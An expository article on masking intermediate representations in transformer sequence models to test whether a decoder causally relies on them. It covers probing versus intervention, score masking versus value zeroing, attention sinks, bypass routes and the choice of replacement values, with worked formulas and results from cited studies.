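# Masking an intermediate representation to test whether a decoder relies on it

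## What it means for a decoder to use an intermediate representation

Masking an intermediate representation tests whether one part of a neural network depends on information that another part has computed. The test applies to sequence models, which turn one sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the sound of a recording, into another, such as a translation or a series of robot movements. Most of these models compute an intermediate representation, which their designers usually intend the later stages to use. An experimenter blocks or replaces this representation, runs the model again on the same input, and compares the outcome with the *intact run*, the run of the unmodified model. A large change suggests that the model relies on the representation. But "relies on" can mean several things, and an experiment can establish one of them without establishing the others.

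### Encoders, decoders and attention

A sequence model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, short stretches of audio, patches of an image) and represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. A layer is one stage of computation that takes in the vectors at all positions and returns an updated vector for each. Training adjusts the layers' parameters over many examples until the outputs improve. The vectors acquire whatever meaning they have as a by-product of this training, without anyone assigning it.

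The classic design for translation has two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input into one vector per input token. The decoder then produces the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the output tokens so far. Most current language models have a single stack that processes both the prompt and the output. For these decoder-only models, "decoder" here means the computation at the output positions.

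Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which a layer adds its results to the vector it received and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the step for layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here Attn is the attention step, h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention's output has been added, and MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Anything an early layer adds to it can stay there through the last layer, whether or not a later layer uses it.

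Attention moves information between positions. The receiving position has a query vector q, and each position i that can supply information has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The score s_i = q·k_i / √d measures how well the query matches each key, where d is the number of entries in q. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and the receiving position gets the weighted average of the values, Σ a_i v_i. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In *score masking*, an experimenter sets a score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Masking the first score in this example raises the other two weights to about 0.73 and 0.27. A layer usually runs several attention computations in parallel, each called an attention head.

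In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder, so a decoder in the classic encoder-decoder design receives the input through cross-attention. A decoder-only model has no cross-attention, and its output positions attend to the prompt through self-attention.

### Levels

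A *level* is one intermediate representation available to the decoder. In the simplest case, a level is the features from one encoder layer. In the standard design, the decoder cross-attends only to the last encoder layer, but some designs let it cross-attend to all of them, which gives it both the surface detail of the early layers and the more abstract features of the late ones.

A level can also consist of words. Some speech translation systems, such as those in *Listening or Reading?* (2025), first transcribe the recording and then translate with access to both the recording and the transcript. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) studies robot policies that take camera images and an instruction and generate text before the tokens for each action. For an instruction to move a piece of corn, the text contains a plan (move to the corn,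 grasp it, lift it), the current subtask, the direction of the next movement and the positions of objects in the image. Other models replace the text with latent tokens, which are continuous vectors that the model feeds back to itself as reasoning steps.

### Decodable and used

The usual way to find out what a level contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the level's vectors as input and predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable* from the level. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that later computation uses the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property.

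*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits amnesic probing, a 2021 method by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, with making the distinction explicit. The method removes the direction w that a probe has found from each vector h, giving h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w. The experimenter then measures how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily reflect how important that property is for the task.

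A clean demonstration needs a task whose relevant variables follow from a rule. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used balanced strings with 20 to 40 bracket types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Three variables describe such a string. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in ([{}]). Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the nesting tree. Top-of-stack is the open bracket that must close next, and it alone determines the type of the correct closing bracket. The models were tiny, with two layers of one attention head each, and solved the task almost perfectly.

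Probes could decode all three variables, though not equally well. In the base model, the estimate of depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, and the estimate of distance correlated with the true distance at 0.35. The top-of-stack probe was right every time. The attention weights were consistent with these results, since at a closing bracket the second layer put about 98 percent or more of its weight on the matching opener.

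When Sharma and colleagues applied score masking to the single link from a closing bracket to its opener, accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking one randomly chosen link instead, a *matched control*, lowered it by 0.014. Deleting the depth direction from the residual stream did not lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Deleting the two dimensions that best carried distance did not lower it either, while deleting two random dimensions lowered it by 0.197.

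The directions for depth and distance do take part in finding the correct opener. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys, attention to that opener fell by 0.778 with eight dimensions removed and by more with sixteen or thirty-two. The results probably differ because the probes took their input from the last layer's output, which comes after the retrieval step, so a deletion there is too late to affect retrieval. Deleting the top-of-stack direction from the residual stream likewise did far less damage than masking the link, although the probe could decode top-of-stack there without error. A finding that a variable is used or not used therefore applies only to a particular place in the network.

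The study is also limited because success in both of its tasks depends on retrieving a single token, which may favour sharp attention links, and the result may not carry over to larger models. Training did not always produce the same solution, even in these small models. In a companion task on subject–verb agreement, masking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the experimenters masked both paths. A *bypass route* is a path like this, by which the same information reaches the output without passing through the masked place.

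A decoder can also use a representation from which a probe recovers little information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image transformer to count simple shapes and copied vectors from a run on one image into a run on another. In the middle layers, a probe recovered the total count poorly from a single object's vector, but copying that vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probe accuracy for such vectors exceeded 90 percent, but copying them had no effect, presumably because no later attention step remained to pass the information on. An experimenter who chose layers by probe accuracy would therefore have chosen layers where copying the vector did not affect the answer.

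Large current systems also show this gap. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a robot's scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different visible object. Probes of two policies recovered the newly named object from the internal vectors with near-perfect accuracy. But across four policies on a simulated benchmark, the robot still went to the originally named object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts.

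### Reading a level out with the decoder itself

Letting the model's own decoder interpret the level might work better than using a probe, which is a separate classifier. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) does this for encoder–decoder models. Normally the output is Dec(f(Enc(w)_n)), where w is the input, n the last encoder layer and f a normalisation step. DecoderLens computes Dec(f(Enc(w)_i)) for an earlier layer i, so the decoder cross-attends to that layer's output and generates text from it.

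When one version of the language model Flan-T5 is asked for the capital of Colombia, its decoder repeats the question if it works from layer 8. It gives a full sentence naming Bogotá from layer 12, "Buenos Aires" from layer 19, and "bogota" from layer 24, the final layer. Across 193 countries with normally capitalised names, the decoder gave more correct capitals from some intermediate layers than from the final layer.

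None of this shows that the intact model uses layer 12. In the intact run the decoder never cross-attends to that layer, whose content can affect the output only through the twelve layers above it, which may keep, change or discard it. DecoderLens shows what the decoder can extract from a level when it has no other encoder output to use. Masking tests whether the output changes when that level is removed and the rest of the model is left as it is. Fluent output is not enough to show that the decoder is using an encoding. Langedijk and colleagues found that, in a model trained to find truth values that satisfy logical formulas, the decoder still produced variables and truth values in the correct order when it received random noise in place of an encoding, so the format came from the decoder alone.

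### The causal diagram

The relation between input, level and output fits in a small diagram. X is the input, Z the level and Y the output.

```
X ───→ Z ───→ Y
│             ↑
└─────────────┘
```

In symbols, Z = g(X) and Y = f(X, Z). The lower arrow stands for everything that reaches the output without passing through Z. In speech translation, it is the recording, which is still available after transcription. For robots, *ARC* (2026) includes this direct path in its definition of reasoning. The model forms an intermediate representation from the task and the history so far, then draws its action from a distribution that depends on the task, the history and the representation. The arrow is absent only when Z is a complete bottleneck, as in the classic encoder-decoder design, where Z is the whole final encoder output.

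Because of the lower arrow, observation alone cannot show whether Y depends on Z. Suppose translations contain "Berlin" whenever the transcript does. The recordings behind those transcripts contain "Berlin" too, so the pattern would appear even if the decoder took nothing from the transcript. Separating the two explanations requires changing the transcript but not the recording, for example, by writing "Berlin" into the transcript of a recording in which the speaker says "Paris".

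In the notation of causal inference, p(Y | Z = z′) is the distribution of outputs among inputs that happen to produce the value z′, while p(Y | do(Z = z′)) is the distribution of outputs when someone sets Z to z′ and leaves X and the rest of the computation alone. For a single input x, the intact run gives f(x, g(x)) and the run under do(Z = z′) gives f(x, z′). All masking is an intervention of this form, and the experimenter has to choose z′, which may be zeros, an average, noise or the content from another input.

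Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use this notation to sort the evidence that different methods supply. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer. An intervention supports the stronger claim that changing this layer changes refusals under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt. Interpreting a null result requires the further assumption that the components under study account for every causal pathway. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists this among the assumptions behind experiments that copy activations between runs. If the lower arrow carries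 the same information as Z, the assumption fails, and masking Z may change nothing even though the decoder was using it.

### Four claims

Using the diagram, we can split "the decoder relies on the level" into four claims, each with its own experiment. In the table, z₀ is a replacement without the level's content, x₀ is a blank input, and x′ is a different input.

| Claim | What the experimenter does | What to compare |
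|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the model needs the level for this performance | Masks the level and leaves the input in place | Score of f(x, z₀) with score of f(x, g(x)) |
| Content dependence: the output varies with what the level contains | Swaps in the level's content from another input | f(x, g(x′)) with f(x, g(x)) |
| Sufficiency: the level alone is enough | Keeps the level and removes the other routes | f(x₀, g(x)) with f(x, g(x)) |
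| Training benefit: training with the level gave a better model | Trains a second model without the level | The two models' scores on the same test |

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested whether a trained English–French translation model needed each of its attention heads by multiplying the output of one head at a time by zero. This changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for half of those 8 the quality improved. Michel and colleagues then reduced each attention layer to its single best head. For most layers, quality fell only a little. For the last cross-attention layer, BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, fell by more than 13 points from the full model's 36. The larger drop makes sense because the decoder receives the source sentence through cross-attention.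 Michel and colleagues described the heads that could be removed without harm as redundant *given the rest of the model*. Removing one head shows only that the model can do without it while the others remain, and removing several such heads together may still reduce translation quality.

Showing content dependence takes more than a drop in performance, because removing a level can also hurt a decoder that only needs something in that place, whatever the content. A swap fills the place with realistic content from another input, so only the content changes. The strongest result is an output that moves towards the other input, as the count did in Huang and Chang's experiment. An output can also vary with the content without following it, as happened with one of the robot policies of Jiang and colleagues. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, the policy's success rate on the original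 tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 percent, so its actions did depend on the instruction. But when the instruction named another object in the scene, the policy went for that object in only 13 percent of attempts.

A sufficiency test does the reverse, keeping the level being tested and removing everything else. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, used this logic to sort the decisions of a BART news summarizer. They let the full model write a summary and measured, at every token, how well the next-word distribution could be reproduced without the source article. They compared the full model with the same summarizer given no article and with the general language model from which it had been trained, both of which received only the summary so far. The measure was the sum of absolute differences between two distributions,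 which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they do not overlap.

On the XSum dataset, both article-free models came within 0.5 of the full model for 17.6 percent of tokens. Many of these were function words, but some were names, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", which the model could produce without the article. For 69.6 percent of tokens, both article-free models differed from the full model by more than 0.5, so the article mattered, as it did for "Cameron" after "David". In two smaller groups, of 2.5 and 2.1 percent, only one of the article-free models matched the full model, which suggests that those phrases were memorised in pre-training or in fine-tuning.

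For the 17.6 percent, the experiment shows that the summary so far is enough to reproduce the prediction. Xu and Durrett say that such a partial input is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, and that the full model might be doing something else internally. The article may well influence "Khan" in the intact run, even though the summary so far would have produced the word anyway. The summary so far also reflects the article, because the full model wrote it with the article available. Earlier output is a bypass route of this sort in any decoder that generates token by token.

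A representation can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. The recording and the transcript are each sufficient but not necessary if the decoder produces the right word whenever either contains it, and each necessary but not sufficient if the decoder needs both. A sufficiency test can also succeed trivially. In the bracket models, copying the correct vector at the closing bracket into a corrupted run restored the right answer every time when done after the second layer's attention. Sharma and colleagues note that this follows from the architecture, since nothing else feeds into the prediction after that point. Copying at any earlier stage restored almost nothing, which was the informative part of their result.

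The fourth claim, training benefit, is about how training changed the model, whereas masking acts on a finished model. Chen and colleagues separated the two by training robot policies on examples that sometimes lacked the reasoning text, so that a policy could later act with or without it. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-90, such a policy succeeded 89.4 percent of the time without generating reasoning, close to the 90.8 percent of a policy that always reasoned first. Another policy learned to write the reasoning in a first phase and to act in a second. It never reasoned at test time but still gained 5.4 percentage points over ordinary training. Adding padding tokens without content made the policy worse, which counts against extra computation as the explanation for the benefit.

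On LIBERO-90, much of the reasoning's value had already gone into the parameters during training, so a test-time experiment alone could have wrongly suggested that the reasoning was worthless. *Fast-WAM* (2026) reports the same pattern for robot models that learn to predict future video frames. Skipping the prediction at test time reduced performance only slightly, while leaving video out of training reduced it much more. On the more varied real-robot tasks of the Bridge dataset, however, the policies of Chen and colleagues improved when trained with reasoning and improved further when they also generated it before acting. Without the reasoning, they more often picked up the wrong object or ran into obstacles.

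## Where to cut: tokens, attention scores or values

There are four usual ways to mask a level: delete its tokens from the sequence, set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity (score masking), set their value vectors to zero (value zeroing), or keep the tokens and overwrite their contents. All four are called "masking" or "ablation", but they change different parts of the computation and can give opposite results for the same token.

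| Cut | What it changes | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the tokens | Sequence length, distances between other tokens, number of computation steps, attention weights | Nothing at the level's own positions |
| Score masking | The weights on all other tokens, which grow | Positions, the level's vectors, copies of its content elsewhere |
| Value zeroing | The level's contribution to the attention output | Positions, the weights at the edited layer, copies elsewhere |
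| Overwriting in place | The content and, usually, the later keys and scores | Positions, number of steps, copies made earlier |

Deleting tokens before the first layer is the most thorough cut, because no other token can have copied anything from the level. It also has the most side effects. Many current language models use rotary position embeddings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, and deleting a block brings the tokens before it closer to those after it. Deletion also removes computation along with information. For example, if a model feeds six latent tokens back to itself, a run without them has six fewer steps.

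Masking attention to a text is not equivalent to leaving the text out. *ModaLens* (2026) measures how much a medical model, MedGemma-27B, depends on an image when it also receives a written report, by counting how often swapping the image for another changes the answer. The answer changed in 12.00 percent of cases without a report, and in 7.75 percent when the report was present but attention to it was blocked from the first layer upward. The block was incomplete, since the answer position could still attend to the report directly. The report's tokens also remained in the sequence, which shifted the position of every later token.

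Overwriting a token's vector in place avoids the shift. If the experimenter overwrites it in the residual stream, every later layer computes that token's keys and values from the new vector, so the attention weights can change too. Overwriting only the value vectors keeps the weights fixed, and value zeroing does this with zeros. Choosing the replacement vector creates other problems.

### How score masking rescales the other weights

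Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive step by step how much score masking raises the remaining weights. Let D = Σ_j exp(s_j) be the denominator of the softmax, so that exp(s_i) = a_i D for every key i. Masking a set of keys turns their terms into exp(−∞) = 0. If those keys held a total weight of m, the denominator loses mD and becomes (1 − m)D. Each remaining key keeps its numerator, so its new weight is

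a_i′ = exp(s_i) / ((1 − m)D) = a_i / (1 − m)

Suppose a decoder position gives 0.6 of its attention to level A, 0.3 to level B and 0.1 to everything else. Masking A removes m = 0.6, so B's weight rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the weight on the rest rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. These increases come only from rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1, since the scores for B and the rest have not changed. They are not evidence that the decoder compensates by turning to B. The ratio between B and the rest is more informative. At the first masked layer, it must stay at 3 to 1. If it changes at a later layer, the scores there have changed in response to the cut.

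Under value zeroing, the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A's contribution disappears from the sum. To compare the two cuts in general, let μ_A be the weighted average of the masked values and μ_R the weighted average of the remaining ones. The attention output is then:

- in the intact run, m μ_A + (1 − m) μ_R
- under score masking, μ_R
- under value zeroing, (1 − m) μ_R

Score masking thus changes the output by m(μ_R − μ_A), and value zeroing changes it by −m μ_A. Score masking has little effect when A's content resembles what remains, and value zeroing when A's values are close to zero. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) makes the point about score masking in the context of dropping tokens to save computation. If the two averages are close, rescaling can keep the error small even when the dropped tokens held much of the attention, but in other cases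 it makes the error larger. *SpargeAttention2* (2026), on a method for speeding up attention, also splits the error into parts from the dropped values and the rescaling.

In the example, suppose each value is a single number. If A and B both carry a 1 and the rest carries a 0, the intact output is 0.9. Masking A's score lowers it to 0.75, while zeroing A's value lowers it to 0.3. Score masking hides most of the loss because the rescaling gives more weight to B, which duplicates A. If A carries a 0 instead, the intact output is 0.3. Zeroing A's value leaves it at 0.3, but masking A's score raises it to 0.75, although A contributed nothing.

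The rescaling differs between heads because m differs. In the extreme case, a mask can let a token attend only to itself, as in *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), a tool for reading out the content of one token's vector. The token's attention weight on itself then becomes exactly 1, however small it was before.

How much a head attends to the level is a poor guide to whether to cut it. Wahba and colleagues tested six models that describe images in words. They ranked the heads by a gradient-based estimate of how much masking each head's attention to the image would lower the score of the next word. Masking the top-ranked heads together lowered the word's log-probability by 0.21 to 0.88 on one dataset and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another, while masking equally large random sets changed it by at most 0.04. Masking the heads that attended most to the image had, on average, at most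 37 percent of the effect of masking the top-ranked ones.

### Attention sinks

In transformers, tokens that receive much of the attention often have values close to zero. An *attention sink* is a token, often the first in the sequence, that receives a disproportionate share of attention from many positions. The softmax plausibly explains the sinks with near-zero values. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that should add nothing at some position still has to put its weight somewhere, and it can put it on a token whose value is close to zero.

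Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that one simple task requires this solution. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. To do this with vanishing error, a single-layer softmax model must put nearly all of its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. If it put weight on ordinary tokens at those positions, it could output zero only by mapping their content to zero, leaving it nothing to average at the trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

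Masking a sink of this kind can increase a model's error even though no information is lost. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a small one-head model in which attention had to add nothing at some positions and make an active change at others. At the first group of positions, 99.29 percent of the attention went to a sink token whose value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting that value to zero left the model's mean squared error at 0.0187. Masking the sink and rescaling the other weights raised the error to 0.144. Rescaling multiplies those weights by about 140, so ordinary tokens that had contributed almost nothing now make up the whole output. Replacing the sink's value with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.500.

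The model relies on this token as a place to send attention, but not for its content. Value zeroing alone would therefore have suggested that the model can do without the token, and score masking alone would have suggested that the token matters. A drop in performance under score masking is weak evidence that a level carries information, unless value zeroing or a swap also causes a drop.

Other sinks show the reverse pattern. Fesser and colleagues trained a second model to copy one token's content to all positions, and attention again concentrated on a single token. Zeroing that token's value in the first layer raised the error from 0.048 to 4.37, while masking the token raised it only to 0.59. In the second layer, zeroing raised the error to 3.07 and masking to 2.27. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in pretrained image models, and attention maps alone do not distinguish them.

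The damage also depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed the strongest sinks in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, through the scores and through the values. The pictures matched their text prompts as well as before, but their appearance changed about six times as much as when Wu and Summa masked the same number of random tokens.

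### Three cuts compared in a robot policy

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, applied score masking, value zeroing and value replacement to the same tokens. They studied π0.5, a robot policy that plans 50 actions at a time, with one token per action. Each action token attends to the images, the instruction and all the other action tokens. Earlier researchers had noticed that the first and last action tokens attract extra attention and called them a radial action sink. In π0.5 the excess was small. These two tokens together received 5.4 percent of the attention among action tokens, compared with 4.0 percent if attention were spread equally.

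Zheng and colleagues ran 250 episodes of simulated household tasks, editing two tokens at a time in every layer. They paired each episode with an unmodified one that had the same starting state and random noise. The unmodified policy succeeded 113 times. For the replacements, they took the value vectors at the same positions from another observation of the same task and rescaled them to the length of the vectors they replaced, so that only the direction changed.

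| Edit | Tokens | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score masking | First and last | +3.2 |
| Value zeroing | First and last | +2.8 |
| Value replacement, three donors | First and last | −3.6, −7.2, −3.2 |
| Value replacement | Third and fourth | −28.4 |
| Value replacement | Third and fifth | −25.2 |

Score masking and value zeroing give similar results here, as the formulas suggest for a small m, because removing 5.4 percent of the attention multiplies the other weights by only about 1.06. Both changes are also small enough that they could be noise. Replacing the endpoint values with mismatched ones harmed the policy somewhat more than removing them.

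Replacing two interior tokens hurt performance far more than the endpoint replacements did. The size of the disturbance does not explain this, since two of the three endpoint replacements changed the robot's executed actions more than the interior ones did. Part of the difference may arise because the robot carries out only the first five actions before it plans again, so the interior tokens all stand for executed actions and the last token never does. Zheng and colleagues did not mask or zero the interior tokens, so the result shows that the policy depends on what those tokens contain, but not whether it could work without them.

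The token that marks the beginning of the prompt did resemble a sink. In one layer it received 78 percent of the attention, and its value vector was much shorter than those of typical image and language tokens. Replacing its value with the one from another observation moved the final actions by a median of 0.003. Score masking moved them by 0.036 and value zeroing by 0.238, whereas score masking had the larger effect on the empty sink of Fesser and colleagues. The value was nearly the same for every observation, so it seems to act as a constant that the later computation depends on. In terms of the four claims, the actions depend on the presence of this value but very little on its content.

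Zeroing the value raised the number of successful episodes from 107 to 140 of 250, and a second run gave a smaller gain of 6.0 points. Zheng and colleagues could not explain the increase. They also found that score masking changed the attention step's output more than value zeroing did (an average of 5.67 against 2.96) but changed the final actions less. The formulas for a single layer therefore do not predict which cut will have the larger effect on the model's final output.

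### Cutting too late

A cut affects only the computation after it. If other positions copied the level's content before the masked layer, the decoder can still use those copies.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) used this property to find where language models identify which task to perform. They gave four models (2.7 to 7 billion parameters) a prompt with five example translations between English and French, followed by a sentence to translate. They masked attention to the examples from one layer through the last, and repeated this for every starting layer.

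Translation quality was close to zero when the mask began in the early layers. Moving the start of the mask up through the middle layers produced jumps of more than 20 BLEU points. Quality then levelled off near that of the unmasked model, at around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM and layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama. By then, the positions of the new sentence apparently contained the task information the model needed. Masking only the last ten layers of Llama would have had almost no effect, and an experimenter might have concluded that the examples did not matter.

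To check whether the plateau meant that the late layers no longer attend to any of the input, Sia and colleagues masked the sentence to be translated along with the examples. Translation quality then recovered only when masking started at much later layers, and in GPT-Neo and Llama it never became comparable to the unmasked model's. The late layers therefore still relied on the sentence, though not on the examples.

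A sweep over layers should begin with a cut at all layers, which shows whether the route matters. Starting the cut at progressively later layers then shows by which layer the content has been passed on. Cutting a single layer tests only that layer, and a null result means little because the content can pass the blocked layer in the residual stream or be read again at the next one. For robot policies, *VLA-Trace* (2026) adds cuts over windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers to make such a bypass less likely. In the experiment on medical reports, blocking any single layer changed at most 2.50 percent of answers, while blocking all layers together changed 7.75 percent.

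A layer sweep needs a matched control at every depth. In *ModaLens*, blocking the report made the model more sensitive to the image only when the block began at or below layer 22. Blocking the question and the instruction also changed answers, but only over layers 22 to 27. In that range, a changed answer might mean that the image had regained influence, or only that the model had lost access to the question.

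When a model generates a long output, the experimenter also has to choose when to cut. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) blocks the answer's attention to the image from a chosen layer upward or from a chosen answer token onward. The keys and values stored before the cut remain available, so earlier answer tokens can still pass on information they took from the image. In the study, a cut counts as applied only if it blocked at least one attention link in the steps the model ran. This check is worth copying because a cut set to begin at the fiftieth token has no effect on a thirty-token answer.

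### Cutting the decoder's access or removing the level upstream

Many models compute one level from another. If the decoder has access to both, the causal diagram has two routes from the first level to the output:

```
Z₁ ───→ Z₂ ───→ Y
│               ↑
└───────────────┘
```

Masking the decoder's attention to Z₁ removes only the direct route from Z₁ to the decoder. Z₂ still contains everything the model put into it from Z₁. Overwriting Z₁ before the model computes Z₂ affects both routes. For example, in an encoder–decoder model whose decoder attends to all encoder layers, masking the decoder's attention to layer 3 leaves layers 4 and above unchanged, although they are all computed from layer 3. Overwriting the output of layer 3 changes every one of them. Masking attention therefore tests whether the decoder needs direct access to a level, while overwriting tests whether the output depends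 on that level at all.

Whether blocking attention reduces accuracy can depend on which positions are blocked. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked attention at all layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Blocking the last position, which produces the answer, from attending to the image had almost no effect on accuracy, but blocking the text tokens from attending to the image greatly reduced it. The model used the image, but the information reached the last position through the text tokens.

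An experimenter can easily overlook one of the positions that collect image information. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that this information went directly to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is in a conversation, but hardly at all to the words of the question. If an experimenter had blocked only the final token, the information could still have passed through the role tokens.

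Different properties of the same level can also take different routes. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studied an image generator that received a reference picture and a text prompt. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the reference damaged the transfer of colour and style far more than blocking the tokens of the new image did. For a person's identity, the pattern was reversed. To confirm the route for colour and style, the experimenters blocked only the new image's access to the reference up to a certain layer, and all attention to and from the reference after it. Colour and style still came through, although the text tokens were the only remaining path. A test that measured only colour would have suggested that the generator did not need direct access to the reference.

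### Masking positions and masking information

A mask applies to positions, but the information an experimenter wants to mask may not be confined to those positions. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026) provide a small example in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A Dyck path is a balanced string of brackets of a single type, written with ones for opening brackets and zeros for closing ones. Its height at any point is the bracket depth, the number of ones so far minus the number of zeros. The zeta map turns each path into another by a fixed rule. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one head to compute this map (up to a reversal of the output) for strings of 26 symbols. The model was almost always right.

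The decoder gave no cross-attention to the ones, and when Huang and colleagues masked its cross-attention to all 13 of them, accuracy hardly fell. A probe on the encoder's vectors recovered the height with 84 percent accuracy. The experiment supports their conclusion that the decoder does not need to read information from the positions of the ones, but it does not test their further conclusion that the encoder had not stored information about the ones at the positions of the zeros.

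Every position in the encoder can attend to every other, so the vector at a zero may already contain information about the ones when the decoder attends to it. The height at a zero depends on how many ones precede it, so if the probe succeeds at the zeros, their vectors contain some of this information. The mask also barely changed the other weights, because the ones had received almost no cross-attention and m was therefore close to zero.

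The decoder would have had enough information even if the encoder had copied nothing. The encoder adds a learned position vector to every symbol, and all strings have the same length and use only two symbols, so the positions of the zeros determine where the ones are. The height at position i is i minus twice the number of zeros up to that point. Blocking the encoder's attention from the zeros to the ones would show whether the model relies on copying between them, but it would not remove the information about the ones, because the decoder could still infer it from the positions of the zeros.

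## What to put in place of the removed representation

Masking a representation requires putting another value in its place, and no value automatically means "absent" to a decoder trained only on real content. Each replacement removes different information, and the same decoder may lose a little performance or a lot depending on the choice.

### Five replacements

As before, g(x) is the level's content for input x, and f(x, z′) is the output when z′ replaces g(x). X′ is an input drawn at random from a reference set, independently of x, and E is the average over that set.

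- Zero: f(x, 0)
- Mean: f(x, E[g(X′)])
- Noise: f(x, g(x) + ε), where ε is random
- Swap: f(x, g(x′)) for another input x′, with the results averaged over many choices of x′
- Optimal constant: f(x, a\*), where a\* is the constant that gives the lowest average loss

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's output into two parts. For a level, this gives g(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average over inputs and δ(x) is the part that varies. Replacing the level with zeros removes both parts, while replacing it with its mean removes only δ(x). Swapping in the level from another input x′ replaces δ(x) with δ(x′). Using an optimal constant removes δ(x) and replaces μ with the constant that disturbs the decoder least. Adding noise keeps both parts but makes them harder to read.

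| Replacement | Removes | Preserves | How unfamiliar it is to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including the average | Nothing | Depends on how far zero lies from normal values |
| Mean | Differences between inputs | Whatever all reference inputs share | Usually close to normal values, but perhaps a value no input produces |
| Noise | Some of the content, more as the noise grows | Some information about the input | Grows with the noise |
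| Swap | This input's own content | Shared content and the normal format | A real value that may contradict the rest of the input |
| Optimal constant | Differences between inputs | Nothing specific to the input | Chosen to disturb the decoder least, but not always a normal value |

The reference set determines what information a mean or a swap preserves. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) discusses a task in which the language model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". For every prompt in the reference set, the next word should be a name. Replacing the representation with the mean therefore preserves the information that a name comes next and removes only the information about which name. Replacing it with zeros removes both, so it tests a larger claim.

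Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement *total* if it is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, means, random swaps and other constants are total. Added noise is only partial, so a null result may mean only that the noise was too weak. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scaled the noise to each unit's variance to make its strength comparable across units.

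A swap also removes only part of the information if the experimenter picks x′ to match x, for example by using the same sentence with different names. The replacement still contains everything the two sentences share, but it contradicts the rest of the input much less than a random replacement does.

Even a mean can leak information, because experimenters often compute it separately for each token position. Only the longest prompts have tokens at the last positions, so the mean there may come from a single prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions.

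If the representation is a vector, as latent tokens are, all five replacements are available. Text, such as a transcript or a written plan, has no obvious average, so a swap is usually the most natural choice.

### Averaging contents and averaging effects

Mean replacement averages the representation's contents and runs the decoder once on that average, giving f(x, E[g(X′)]). Swapping runs the decoder on each real content and then averages the results, giving E[f(x, g(X′))] if the output itself is the result of interest. The two agree if the output is a linear function of the representation, but otherwise they can disagree completely.

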